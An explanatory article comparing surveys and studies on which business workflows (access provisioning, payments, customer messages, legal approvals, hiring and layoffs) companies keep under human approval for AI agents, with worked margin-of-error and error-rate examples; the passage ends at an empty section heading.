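# Which business decisions companies keep under human approval: security, finance, customer, legal and HR workflows compared

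## What human approval means and how surveys measure it

Human approval means that a program may prepare a step, such as a payment or a change to someone's login rights, but a named person must agree before it takes effect. Companies have long applied the same rule to employees, for instance when a manager countersigns a purchase. AI models can now operate other software, so companies also have to decide which steps a model may take alone. The choice comes up in security (who may use which systems, and how to respond to a break-in), finance and purchasing, messages to customers, legal approvals, and staff decisions such as hiring and dismissal.

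Most of the evidence on which decisions executives keep under human approval comes from surveys, and firms that sell AI, automation or advice paid for most of them. Pollsters also use "agent", "approval" and "trust" differently, so percentages from different surveys often can't be compared, even when they look similar.

### Agents, workflows and five levels of approval

A workflow is a repeated sequence of steps that ends in a business result, such as hiring a person or paying a supplier. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out several steps and acts in other systems, for example by paying an invoice or changing an account. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition of an agent, even among the companies that build them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes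 a language model directing its own process and use of tools. An executive who tells a pollster that her company uses agents may mean a chatbot that looks up order numbers or a program that spends money.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers choose to design an agent to work without its user. A very capable agent may have to stop for approval before each action, while a simple one whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised. So a company may require human approval even if it thinks the AI does the job well, because it cares more about who is accountable for the result.

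Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea equipment. Five levels are enough for business approvals. An agent that reorders office supplies can serve as an example. It tracks the stock of paper and toner, compares suppliers' prices, fills a basket, places the order and pays with a company card. An office manager is responsible for it.

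1. A person approves every action. The agent fills a basket with ten boxes of paper and stops. The manager checks the quantity, the price and the supplier, then presses a button. Until she does, no order goes out.
2. A person approves most actions. The manager exempts a short list, say repeat orders of the same paper from the same supplier at the same price. Everything else still waits for her.
3. Exception review. The agent now orders and pays alone unless it meets a case on a list: a new supplier, an item the office has never bought, a basket above $500. The $500 limit is an approval threshold, a fixed amount above which a person must approve.
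4. Notice after the fact. The agent buys what the office seems to need and the manager gets a message afterwards. She can no longer stop an order, only try to undo it. With paper that means a return label. With 2,000 envelopes printed with the wrong address, it probably means a loss.
5. Unsupervised. The agent orders and pays, and nobody approves the purchase or hears about it. The manager may find out from the card statement.

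Surveys often use "human in the loop" for any of the first three levels, which hides the biggest difference between levels, the one between approving most actions and reviewing exceptions. If the manager goes on holiday without naming a deputy, the toner order waits for her approval under the second level but goes through without it under exception review.

Exception review also depends on a person or a system identifying the exceptions. Software can easily check a basket total against a $500 limit, but deciding what counts as "unusual" or "high-stakes" takes judgement. Feng and colleagues list how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential as an open problem. They also worry about rubber-stamping, where a person approves proposals without checking their substance.

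The answer options in surveys follow this ladder only roughly. *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work* (Gillespie, 2026) reports a survey of 518 US executives for Zapier, which sells automation software. Its categories were approval of every action, of most actions, of high-stakes actions only, and of none. Even the strictest category covered only actions that are feasible to review by hand, so a company could choose it while leaving many actions unreviewed. The survey covered notice separately, by asking executives whether they would accept an AI taking a given action without telling them first. An executive who said no may want the power to veto the action, or may only want to be told beforehand.

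### Four questions that headlines merge

Surveys can ask leaders what they expect AI to do, what they would trust it to do, what their company permits, or what AI already does there. The same person can give different but consistent answers to these questions. For example, a finance director might expect agents to handle all routine purchasing within three years but trust the current one with no more than $100. Her company's policy might permit $500, while the agent has been off since spring because a supplier changed its website.

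Expectations are the easiest of the four to state, because a wrong forecast usually commits the company to nothing. Trust is an individual's attitude. Fortune (2025) reported that "only 6% of companies" fully trust AI agents to run core business processes on their own. The figure comes from a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, which Harvard Business Review Analytic Services ran and the automation firm Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored. The result doesn't mean that the other 94% of companies forbid the practice, because a leader who lacks full trust may still approve a trial.

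Gillespie asked about trust and permission separately, as more surveys should. Of the executives, 49% personally trusted AI to make most decisions without human review, while 15% said their companies let AI work with no approval at all. Another 30% said their companies step in only for high-stakes actions, which also leaves most decisions to AI. Together, these two groups make up 45%, close to the share who personally trusted AI with most decisions.

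Measuring how companies already use agents requires usage records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use another program) made by its customers' software. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are better evidence than opinions because they describe behaviour, but they come from one provider, almost half the calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's own model classified them. The 73% also can't be converted into a share of workflows, because one workflow can involve many calls. If an agent that orders supplies checks the toner, looks up three prices and places one order, it makes five tool calls, and the manager may have seen only the last.

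Zapier's *The future of AI transformation in 2026*, published in October 2025, variously describes the same 40% for security and identity management as what leaders "trust" AI to manage, will "allow" it to manage, and "forecast" it will manage. Zapier did not publish the survey question, so outsiders cannot tell which of these it measured. Forecast is the safest reading because it requires the fewest assumptions about how any company behaves.

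### How the question shapes the answer

Survey percentages depend on whether respondents can choose several workflows or only one. Suppose 100 leaders would all let an agent handle both access requests and invoices. If they can select every workflow that applies, both score 100%. If each must choose one, and 60 think of access requests first, the result is 60% against 40%, and a reader could wrongly conclude that most leaders want a person to approve invoices. In Zapier's 2025 survey, the shares for the three named workflows and for leaders who will always want approval on everything add up to exactly 100%. This suggests that each leader could choose only one answer, though Zapier does not say so. If so, a workflow's low score may mean only that few leaders thought of it first.

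The word "never" also makes survey answers hard to interpret. A leader may think agents are too error-prone for legal approvals this year but might be fine in five. If a survey asks what AI should never do, ticking legal approvals would suggest she objects on principle, while leaving the box blank would suggest she has no concerns. "All" and "some" matter too, because they can produce compatible figures that make very different headlines. In Zapier's survey, only 4% said they would always need human approval for all workflows, while 98% said some workflows should never be fully automated.

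Answers about the same task can also differ depending on whether a survey asks what workers want or what the task needs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 US workers how much they wanted an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, and then how much collaboration the task would need to go well. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of the tasks, but in 45.2% of occupations the level of involvement they most often wanted was an equal partnership between person and machine. Reporting only the first figure would make workers seem eager to hand work over.

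Shao and colleagues also had workers rate only tasks from their own occupation that they confirmed they knew, while 52 AI experts separately judged what the technology could do. Executive surveys seldom match respondents to tasks this closely. All 200 of Zapier's respondents in 2025 were technology leaders. About eight of them worked in security, compliance or risk, and the list of functions includes no HR, legal or finance department, so respondents were judging other people's work when asked whether AI should handle dismissals. The 2026 survey admitted only executives at companies with a written AI policy, who presumably work under more formal controls than the average firm.

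### Sampling error and what it leaves out

Even a perfect question put to the right people gives a slightly different result each time, because a different set of people answers. For a random sample the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%: across many random samples, about 95 in 100 would produce a range that contains the true value. With 200 respondents and a result of 50%, p(1−p)/n is 0.25/200, or 0.00125. Its square root is about 0.035, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.069. The margin is therefore about 7 points either way, and the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 43% to 57%.

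The margin of error is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. It grows quickly in small subgroups. For eight security specialists, the formula gives 35 points, which makes the percentage of little use. The gap between two answers is less certain than either answer alone. If 30% of 200 people choose one workflow and 25% choose another, the margin on that five-point gap is about ten points, so the true ranking could easily be the reverse.

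All of this assumes that respondents were chosen at random, but most surveys of executives recruit from online panels, whose members signed up themselves. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of sampling error does not apply to such polls. Part of the reason, according to OPRE (2024), a US government research office, is that opt-in panels are not drawn from a list of the population, so researchers cannot work out whom they missed. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because executives who never join panels would be missing from a sample of 5,000 as well as from one of 200.

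Pew Research Center (2023) compared survey panels with 28 benchmarks for US adults. Estimates from randomly recruited panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and those from opt-in samples were off by 5.8. The error may be larger or smaller for executives, and no benchmark exists for what they think about AI agents, so the error in these surveys is unknown. It is probably larger for subgroups. Dutwin (2025) argues that opt-in estimates are less stable for subgroups, though he runs AmeriSpeak, a panel that competes with opt-in panels.

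Some survey respondents are not who they claim to be. In *Opt-in Online Research*, presented at AAPOR's annual conference, Langer (2026) described a US criminal case over $10 million of fraudulent market survey data, in which some of the defendants paid people to pose as genuine respondents. He also cited research by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across several panels, and in 41% at one. Panel members earn a fee only if they qualify, which gives them a reason to give whatever answer they think will get them past the screening questions. They can easily claim, for example, to be a director at a company with an AI policy.

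Gillespie nonetheless gives a margin of about ±4% for the 518 executives, close to the 4.3 points that the formula produces. *AAPOR-Required Disclosure Elements* says a non-random survey should report such a figure only with a detailed description of the statistical model behind it, and Zapier's methodology note has none. For these surveys, the formula's result is best treated as a minimum, so a gap smaller than the margin means little and even a somewhat larger one may not mean much more.

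### Why the sponsor's business matters

A sponsor rarely needs to invent data to shape a survey's findings, because it chooses the questions, the respondents, the results to publish and the wording around each number. Zapier sells automation, so it benefits when leaders seem ready to let AI work alone. It also sells a feature that pauses a workflow until a person approves, and Gillespie recommends that feature in the middle of the results, just before discussing the costs of unsupervised AI. Because Zapier can benefit from support for either autonomy or human approval, readers can't correct for its interests by adjusting every figure in the same direction.

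The commentary usually deserves more suspicion than the percentages. Gillespie writes that companies that approve every feasible action spend more than those that step in only for high-stakes work, but get no better output. The article doesn't compare output or spending between the two groups. Anthropic also has a stake, since it sells the model whose use it measured, but it published a long list of limitations, including that customers may review actions at a point Anthropic cannot see.

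The practical remedy is to disclose how a survey was done. AAPOR's disclosure list includes the sponsor and any other original source of funds, the exact wording and answer options, the recruitment method, the dates and the sample size. Zapier's 2025 report gives the sample size and the respondents' seniority and functions, but not the questions or the fieldwork dates. The 2026 article adds the dates and the name of the polling firm, Centiment, but not the questionnaire.

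## How executives rank the functions

For its October 2025 report, Zapier asked 200 technology leaders in the US, Canada and Europe which business-critical workflows they expected AI to manage without human intervention. Security and identity management came first (40%), ahead of finance and procurement (31%) and customer communications (25%). The workflows they most often said AI will never manage were sensitive workforce actions such as hiring, promotions and layoffs (30%), legal and compliance approvals (29%), and finance or budget decisions (26%).

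Leaders seem to expect to hand over work that follows written rules and keep work that needs judgement. Later surveys mostly agree about which functions are sensitive, but they also suggest that the function is only a rough guide, because executives' answers depend heavily on the size of the action, the law that applies to it and how easily someone can undo it.

### Rules on one side, judgement on the other

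Zapier gives a reason for each answer. Its security category covers access provisioning (giving, changing and removing people's rights to use systems), where the rules and controls are clear. For example, a program can give a new accountant access to the ledger on her first day and remove it on her last without knowing anything else about her. Finance and procurement covers approvals, invoices and vendor onboarding, which follow a hierarchy that company policy already sets. In customer communications, which covers escalated complaints and service updates, automation makes responses more consistent.

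Zapier adds that customer communications still require oversight to protect customers' trust, although the question was about work without human intervention. Some leaders who chose this answer may have been thinking of workflows in which people review only the exceptions.

Zapier explains the "never" list in terms of accountability and discretion. It says hiring and layoffs call for interpersonal judgement and ethics. Legal and compliance approvals need a person who can answer for them and make sure the company meets regulatory standards. Budget decisions involve priorities and trade-offs that depend on context. These reasons are plausible, but Zapier doesn't say that it asked leaders for them, so they may be its own explanation of the results.

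Finance appears on both lists because the two entries describe different work. Someone paying a routine invoice checks that it matches the order and the delivery note. Deciding whether to cut the travel budget and hire two more engineers requires choosing between things the company wants. A finance director could expect AI to pay invoices alone but never to make budget decisions, and a single score for "finance" would hide that difference.

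Among leaders, 83% also said error rates must stay at 5% or below in high-stakes operations. Even within a 5% limit, a company that makes 2,000 payments a month could get 100 of them wrong. Many of the 83% would presumably want a far lower rate for payments, but the published figure doesn't separate them from leaders who would accept exactly 5%. It also doesn't distinguish minor errors, such as a misspelt name on an invoice, from much more serious ones, such as a transfer to the wrong account. A company therefore couldn't use the figure to set a limit for any particular workflow.

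### How firm the ranking is

Zapier's first list is probably a count of first choices rather than a ranking of trust. Each leader could probably pick only one answer, because the shares add up to exactly 100%, including the 4% who would always want human approval for every workflow. Zapier also reports that 71% of leaders are confident that AI will fully manage internal, rules-driven workflows such as identity management and procurement, which is exactly the sum of the shares for security (40%) and finance (31%). If leaders could have picked both, some surely would have, and the combined share would be lower. For example, if half of the finance group had also picked security, it would be about 56%. The single-choice format is still an inference, because Zapier might have added two overlapping shares by mistake.

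If the inference is right, 71% of leaders picked a workflow other than customer communications and 4% want a person to approve everything, so the 25% for customer communications doesn't mean that the other 75% object to AI writing to customers without human approval.

Respondents could probably choose only one answer for the "never" list too. Its three shares add up to 85%, and another 2% said every workflow could eventually run without people, which leaves 13% for answers that Zapier did not publish. Many of the respondents who didn't choose workforce actions probably chose legal approvals or budgets instead, so the 30% for workforce actions doesn't mean that the other 70% would let AI lay people off.

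Even as a count of first choices, the order is only partly reliable. When each person picks one option, the margin of error on the gap between two shares is

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is again the number of respondents. For security and finance, the shares add up to 0.71 and the squared gap is 0.0081. Subtracting and dividing by 200 gives about 0.0035, whose square root is 0.059, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 12 points. Security leads finance by only nine points, so its lead could be chance. Its lead over customer communications is 15 points, with a margin of 11, which is large enough to take seriously. Finance leads customer communications by six points, well within a margin of ten. The answers on the "never" list are at most four points apart, again with a margin of about ten, so the survey gives no good reason to think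 that leaders guard staff decisions more closely than legal approvals or budgets.

The choice of respondents probably affects the ranking more than sampling error does. Most worked in IT operations and infrastructure (38%), data and analytics (37%) or engineering (21%), and no group came from legal, HR or finance. Technology departments usually run access provisioning, while the workflows on the "never" list mostly belong to other departments. The respondents may have put security first because they know how mechanical much of the work is, and HR directors might have put holiday requests first instead.

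### The rules companies use to decide

In a July 2026 survey reported by Gillespie, Zapier asked 518 US executives about company rules and particular actions, which avoids the problem of one vote per person. Of these executives, 26% said people at their company approve every AI action that is feasible to review by hand, 29% said most actions, 30% said only high-stakes actions, and 15% said their companies have no approval at all. These levels describe whole companies, though. A company that approves most actions might still let AI reset passwords without approval, and one that reviews only high-stakes work might count every job offer as high-stakes.

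The survey also covered how companies decide what needs approval. Regulation or compliance was the most common criterion (66%), followed by the department or function (62%), whether someone can undo the action (52%), and its dollar value or business impact (49%). The shares add up to far more than 100%, so executives could evidently name more than one criterion.

These criteria help explain why rankings by function can mislead. In customer service, for example, correcting a phone number in a customer's record costs nothing and takes seconds to reverse. Emailing 40,000 customers the wrong price can't be undone, and the company may have to honour that price. A policy based only on department would treat these jobs the same, despite their differences in reversibility and potential cost.

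The criteria also overlap. If a company has a lawyer approve every contract because a regulator expects it, one executive might report that as a rule about regulation and another as a rule about the legal department. Regulation may also rank first partly because the sample left out companies without a written AI policy. Small firms without one might think about money first.

Executives also said which of four actions they would accept from AI without hearing about it first. Updating a customer record was the most acceptable (79%), followed by scheduling a meeting with someone outside the company (72%), posting to the company's social media account (61%) and approving a budget line under $1,000 (60%). Gillespie comments that once AI touches the budget, "most want a human in the room," but by her own figure, most executives would accept AI approving the small budget line. Support for that action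 is still 19 points lower than for updating a customer record, far more than sampling error would explain.

In Zapier's report from the previous autumn, by contrast, budget decisions were on the "never" list and customer communications came last among the workflows that AI might run alone. Executives may have become more relaxed in nine months, but the two surveys had different respondents and asked very different questions. Respondents may have taken "finance or budget decisions" to mean a plan for the whole company, while a $1,000 limit caps what the company can lose from any single mistake. I would expect much lower figures if the question had said $100,000, though Zapier didn't publish that comparison.

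### What companies permit and what leaders trust

EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, asked a much larger group what their organizations already allow. With the research firm Oxford Economics, it surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries between 17 July and 19 August 2026, of whom 1,606 were C-suite executives and 148 were senior government officials. All had at least moderate responsibility for AI, and their organizations all used agents and had revenue or budgets of at least $250 million. The sample therefore leaves out small firms and any organization that decided against agents. EY sells consulting and assurance services, so it gains if leaders conclude that they need better controls.

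Many more organizations used agents than gave them authority to make decisions. Of the organizations, 83% used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents and 60% for customer-facing tasks, but only 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. For example, EY reports that 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts.

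An agent that initiates a payment may only fill in the transfer and leave a treasurer to release the money, which would count as human approval. The share of organizations that let agents pay without anyone's approval could therefore be well below 21%. A lawyer may also have approved a contract's terms before an agent signs and executes it, although that step sounds more final than initiating a payment. EY's release doesn't define "material", so respondents may have had decisions of very different sizes in mind.

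EY also asked whether organizations trusted agents to act without prior human approval. It split the answers by whether organizations reported being able to monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Among organizations that reported these abilities, 54% trusted agents to act without prior approval on financial transactions, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%.

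The higher figures describe only 6% of the sample, or about 105 organizations. Weighting the two groups by size gives overall shares of roughly 34% for financial transactions and 25% for regulatory filings, which better represent a typical respondent. The lower share for filings is consistent with the place of legal and compliance approvals on Zapier's "never" list. The nine-point gap among the other 1,649 organizations is well outside the usual margin of error for a sample of that size.

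EY notes that its comparisons show only correlation, and it relied on leaders' own descriptions of their controls. Good controls may well make leaders more willing to trust agents, since a company that can catch and reverse a bad payment loses less from it. Companies may also build controls because they want to use agents for payments. Or some respondents may be optimists who rate both their controls and their agents highly.

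Survey answers about permission can also change quickly. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either let agents make certain changes to live software based on automated checks alone or were preparing to allow it within a year, but in August the share was 56%. Although the title refers to trust, the figure combines current permission with plans. Few companies rewrite their policies within a month, so much of the fall may come from changed plans or a different mix of respondents. Either way, a ranking from one survey wave is a weak basis for a lasting policy.

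### Trust by task in two earlier surveys

In April 2025, PwC, which sells advice on AI, asked 308 US executives which tasks they trusted AI agents to handle. Data analysis came first with 38%, followed by performance improvement (35%), daily collaboration with human team members (31%), autonomous employee interactions (22%) and financial transactions (20%). The 18-point gap between data analysis and financial transactions is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point gap between employee interactions and financial transactions is too small to rank one above the other.

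Finance ranked near the top of Zapier's list and at the bottom of PwC's, partly because the surveys offered different options. PwC's respondents could choose data analysis, where a person normally reads the result before anyone acts on it, while Zapier's three published workflows all involve taking action. Zapier's figures are also best read as forecasts, while PwC asked about trust. "Autonomous employee interactions" is harder to interpret because it could mean answering a question about holiday entitlement or telling someone that she has lost her job, which executives would surely treat differently.

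PwC found that more than half of companies were using agents, or planning to within six months, in customer service (57%), sales and marketing (54%), and IT and cybersecurity (53%). Agents were therefore at least as common in customer service as in IT, but customer communications trailed security by 15 points when Zapier asked about work without human intervention. These results are compatible because a company can have an agent draft every reply and still have a person review and send it.

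PwC's 20% for financial transactions and EY's figure of about 34%, from 15 months later, come from surveys too different to measure a change in trust. EY surveyed only organizations that already used agents, while 18% of PwC's respondents said their companies used none. The surveys also differed in their countries, the seniority of their respondents and their questions.

Workday's *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,950 people that Hanover Research carried out in May and June 2025. Workday sells HR and finance software. Respondents trusted AI agents most with IT support and skills development, and least with hiring, finance and legal matters. The release gives no percentages for this ranking, so readers can't tell how large the gaps are.

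Workday and Zapier both rank technical work at the top and hiring and legal work at the bottom, but their respondents may have been too similar for this to count as independent support. The "employees" in Workday's release were full-time decision-makers and software implementation leaders, and Computer Weekly's *Workday research* describes the decision-makers as business IT decision-makers. If that description is right, both firms surveyed mainly technology people and found that they are most comfortable with AI in their own field. The agreement would be more convincing if it came from lawyers or recruiters.

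ITPro's *Workers view agents as 'important teammates'* made this less clear by reporting that staff in finance, hiring and legal are far more wary of agents than staff in IT support. Workday's release makes a different claim, that trust depends on the task. An IT manager's doubts about AI in hiring don't show what recruiters think.

Finance workers seem fairly relaxed about agents. In the release, 76% of them believed agents would help make up for the shortage of accountants and other finance professionals, and only 12% worried about losing their jobs. The release has no matching figures for other departments, so the size of any difference is unknown. But finance was among the areas where respondents overall trusted agents least, so finance workers may be more hopeful about AI in their field than outsiders are. They could still favor strict approval rules while hoping agents will ease the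 staff shortage. The top uses for agents in finance were forecasting and budgeting (32%), financial reporting (32%) and fraud detection (30%), none of which requires an agent to move money.

Respondents were least comfortable with agents operating in the background without human knowledge (24%), followed by an agent managing them (30%). ASIS International's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* adds that 40% were comfortable with AI making critical financial decisions. It describes the 24% as comfort with AI that works "without direct human oversight", a weaker condition than Workday's. For example, a payment agent that sends its manager a daily list of transfers works with human knowledge, even if nobody approves the transfers. Some people who object to agents working without human knowledge might accept that one.

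Workday, like EY, found more trust among organizations that had gone further with agents. Of respondents who were still exploring agents, 36% trusted their organization to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those further along. Exposure may drive trust, as Workday concludes, but organizations that distrust agents are also less likely to get past the exploring stage. The question was also about trust in the employer, not in the software.

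### Which tasks people would delegate, and why

Academic researchers have asked about delegation in more detail, usually by having each person rate several specific tasks. Shao and colleagues, who studied 844 tasks in 104 occupations, also asked workers why they wanted to automate a task. When workers were at least moderately keen to do so, they most often said it would free their time for high-value work (69.4% of responses). They cited repetitiveness and better quality in 46.6% of responses each, and stress in 25.5%. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or whose loss might threaten their jobs, though both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22).

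Executives in the surveys consider what might happen to the company, such as a fine or a payment it can't recover. Workers also consider how their own day would change. An invoice clerk may be glad to stop matching documents but miss the phone calls with suppliers, even if the company regards both tasks as low-risk.

Shao and colleagues offer some support for keeping people involved in staff decisions. Tasks that workers rated as needing essential human involvement stood out for interpersonal communication, and the AI experts' ratings also pointed to domain expertise. Layoffs and promotions involve a lot of both. But the experts' ratings varied widely within a single field. They judged that AI could mostly handle computer programmers' tasks on its own, while IT project managers' tasks mostly needed human input to succeed. A survey that offers "IT" as a single answer would hide this difference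 by averaging the two.

Workers and experts also disagreed about how much human involvement tasks needed. They chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks, and for 47.5% the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. If technology leaders' views are closer to the experts', they may allow more automation of HR or legal work than the people in those departments would choose.

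*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports an April to July 2026 survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person rated how much of the task AI should do in nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, 2.07 for personal finance, 1.96 for workplace tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

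Communication did well here, while customer communications came last on Zapier's first list. But people were rating everyday tasks in their own lives, and a clumsy message to a friend is easier to fix than a wrong promise to thousands of customers. Answers on personal finance were split, with 17.0% wanting AI to do the entire task and 18.7% wanting it to do none of it. Some of that split may come from differences between the scenarios within each area, much as results for invoices and budgets differed within finance in Zapier's report.

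Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each attitude related to people's desire for more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent had by far the strongest link, with each extra point on a five-point scale associated with about 0.47 points more desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task (0.16 points) or expected it to save them money (0.07 for each point on that scale), and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling (−0.08). Privacy concern was high for personal finance, but it had no separate link to desired automation after accounting for the other attitudes. The study measured trust and desired automation at the same time, so it can't show that raising trust would cause people to delegate more.

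When the researchers asked how AI should do the task, many people wanted it to do most of the work and leave the last step to them. One participant wanted an agent to find and coordinate times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, and it closely resembles human approval in a company. In their coding, however, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person, while 48.0% asked AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself. Some people may not have mentioned having the final say because they took it for granted. The researchers didn't ask about it directly, and they showed the question only to people who wanted at least some automation.

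In 76.8% of answers about scheduling appointments, respondents asked AI to act on its own. In Zapier's 2026 survey, 72% of executives would let AI schedule an outside meeting without telling them first. The questions differ too much for the similarity between these figures to be meaningful, but both groups seem comfortable giving AI a task where someone can fix a mistake with a second message.

### The figures by function

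The table groups the main executive figures by function. Percentages in different rows are comparable only where the question type and the respondents match.

| Function | Figure | Question type | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and access | 40% chose security and identity management as work AI will run alone | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
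| Finance | 31% chose finance and procurement as work AI will run alone | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
| Finance | 26% chose finance or budget decisions as work AI will never manage | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
| Finance | 60% would accept AI approving a budget line under $1,000 without notice | Personal acceptance | Gillespie, 2026: 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy |
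| Finance | 21% let agents initiate financial transactions | Permission | EY, 2026: 1,754 leaders at organizations that use agents |
| Finance | 54% with connected controls and 33% of the rest trust agents with transactions without prior approval | Trust | EY, 2026: about 105 and 1,649 leaders |
| Finance | 20% trust agents with financial transactions | Trust | PwC, 2025: 308 US executives |
| Finance | 40% are comfortable with AI making critical financial decisions | Comfort | ASIS International on the Workday survey, 2025: 2,950 decision-makers and implementation leaders |
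| Customers | 25% chose customer communications as work AI will run alone | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
| Customers | 79% would accept AI updating a customer record without notice, and 61% posting on social media | Personal acceptance | Gillespie, 2026: 518 US executives at companies with an AI policy |
| Customers | 60% use agents for customer-facing tasks | Current use, with or without approval | EY, 2026: 1,754 leaders at organizations that use agents |
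| Legal | 29% chose legal and compliance approvals as work AI will never manage | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
| Legal | 19% let agents sign and execute contracts | Permission | EY, 2026: 1,754 leaders at organizations that use agents |
| Legal | 46% with connected controls and 24% of the rest trust agents with regulatory filings without prior approval | Trust | EY, 2026: about 105 and 1,649 leaders |
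| HR | 30% chose sensitive workforce actions as work AI will never manage | Expectation, probably one choice each | Zapier, 2025: 200 technology leaders |
| HR | 22% trust agents with autonomous employee interactions | Trust | PwC, 2025: 308 US executives |
| HR | 30% are comfortable with an agent managing them | Comfort | Workday, 2025: 2,950 decision-makers and implementation leaders |

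## Access rights and security incidents

Security work includes access provisioning, which happens daily and can usually wait an hour, and incident response, where an hour's delay can let an intruder into more machines. Zapier put both in one category, which 40% of leaders chose, but its explanation, that the rules are clear, concerned only user accounts and permissions. In 2026 surveys of IT and security staff, which covered incidents in more detail, many companies let AI make small repairs alone, but few let it handle a serious break-in without a person.

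### How a company grants and removes access

Suppose a company hires a payroll clerk. HR enters her job title and start date in the staff records. The access system looks up the title in a table of each role's rights, which for a payroll clerk might be email, the staff directory and permission to enter hours in the payroll software. It then creates her accounts. IT departments call this role-based access control.

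A year later she moves to purchasing, and the system should add her new rights and remove the old ones. A missed removal is harder to spot, because she would notice a missing purchasing login within minutes but has no reason to report that she can still open the payroll files. Every few months, her manager gets a list of everything she can open and confirms or strikes out each entry, which catches old mistakes if the manager reads the list. The system should close her accounts on her last day at the company.

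Most access decisions follow written rules, so ordinary software can handle them without an AI model. A lookup table gives the same answer every time, and that answer is wrong only if the table or the staff record is wrong. AI is more useful when a request arrives as an email such as "Sam needs whatever Priya had", but the written rules help least with these requests, and Priya may have collected rights over six years that Sam shouldn't have.

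Access requests that don't match a role need human judgement. Administrators can change other people's access, so wrongly granting administrator rights to one person can lead to many more wrong grants. If a contractor asks for access to a single confidential folder for three weeks, someone has to decide whether the reason is good enough. Duties can also conflict, for instance if the same person could add a supplier and pay it. Software can flag that combination if someone has listed it as a conflict, but a person has to decide whether an office with two employees can accept the risk.

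Kiteworks' *Sysadmins Limit AI Autonomy in Production Systems* acknowledges that access controls enforce whatever rules a security team defines but can't work out a safe scope for a given role. Kiteworks sells such controls, so it has little reason to understate what they can do.

An AI agent's account is very valuable to an intruder if the agent can grant access to company systems. The consulting firm Deloitte suggests that companies track how long they take to revoke an agent's access and what share of their agents can open only the systems and data they need. Both measures matter more for an agent that grants access than for one that summarizes documents.

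### What a 5% error rate would mean for access

Suppose a company handles 1,000 access requests a month, of which 900 match a role and 100 are exceptions. Assume that AI makes mistakes equally often on both kinds, that every mistake leaves someone with access they shouldn't have, and, optimistically, that human reviewers catch every mistake in the requests they review.

| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Wrong grants a month at 5% error | Wrong grants a month at 0.5% error |
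|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every request | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception review | 100 | 45 | 4.5 |
| Unsupervised | 0 | 50 | 5 |

If each review takes five minutes, reviewing every request takes about 83 hours a month, and reviewing only the exceptions takes about eight. Exception review then saves 100 minutes for each wrong grant it lets through at a 5% error rate, and 1,000 minutes at 0.5%. Tracing one wrong grant, checking what the person opened and revoking the access could easily take more than 100 minutes, so at 5% the company might save nothing even if the mistakes did no harm.

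Wrong grants also accumulate until someone finds them. If managers check access every three months, 135 wrong grants will have built up by each check at a 5% error rate, and about 14 at 0.5%.

The 5% limit that most of Zapier's leaders named for high-stakes work would therefore not be safe here, at least as an overall average. Whether 0.5% is safe depends on the rights requested. Suppose ten of the 100 exceptions are requests for administrator rights. An unsupervised agent would get about six of these wrong a year at 5%, and about one every 20 months at 0.5%. Even that may be too many, because one person wrongly given administrator rights can do more damage than 45 people who can read an old sales folder. A company could reasonably accept 0.5% for shared folders while requiring human approval for every administrator account.

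The company would also have to find out the agent's error rate. If it checks 100 routine access grants at random and finds no mistakes, the rate is almost certainly below 5%, because an agent with a 5% error rate would produce a clean sample less than 1% of the time. But an agent with a 2% error rate would produce one about 13% of the time, so a clean sample is weak evidence that the rate is as low as 0.5%.

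### What AI already does alone in IT departments

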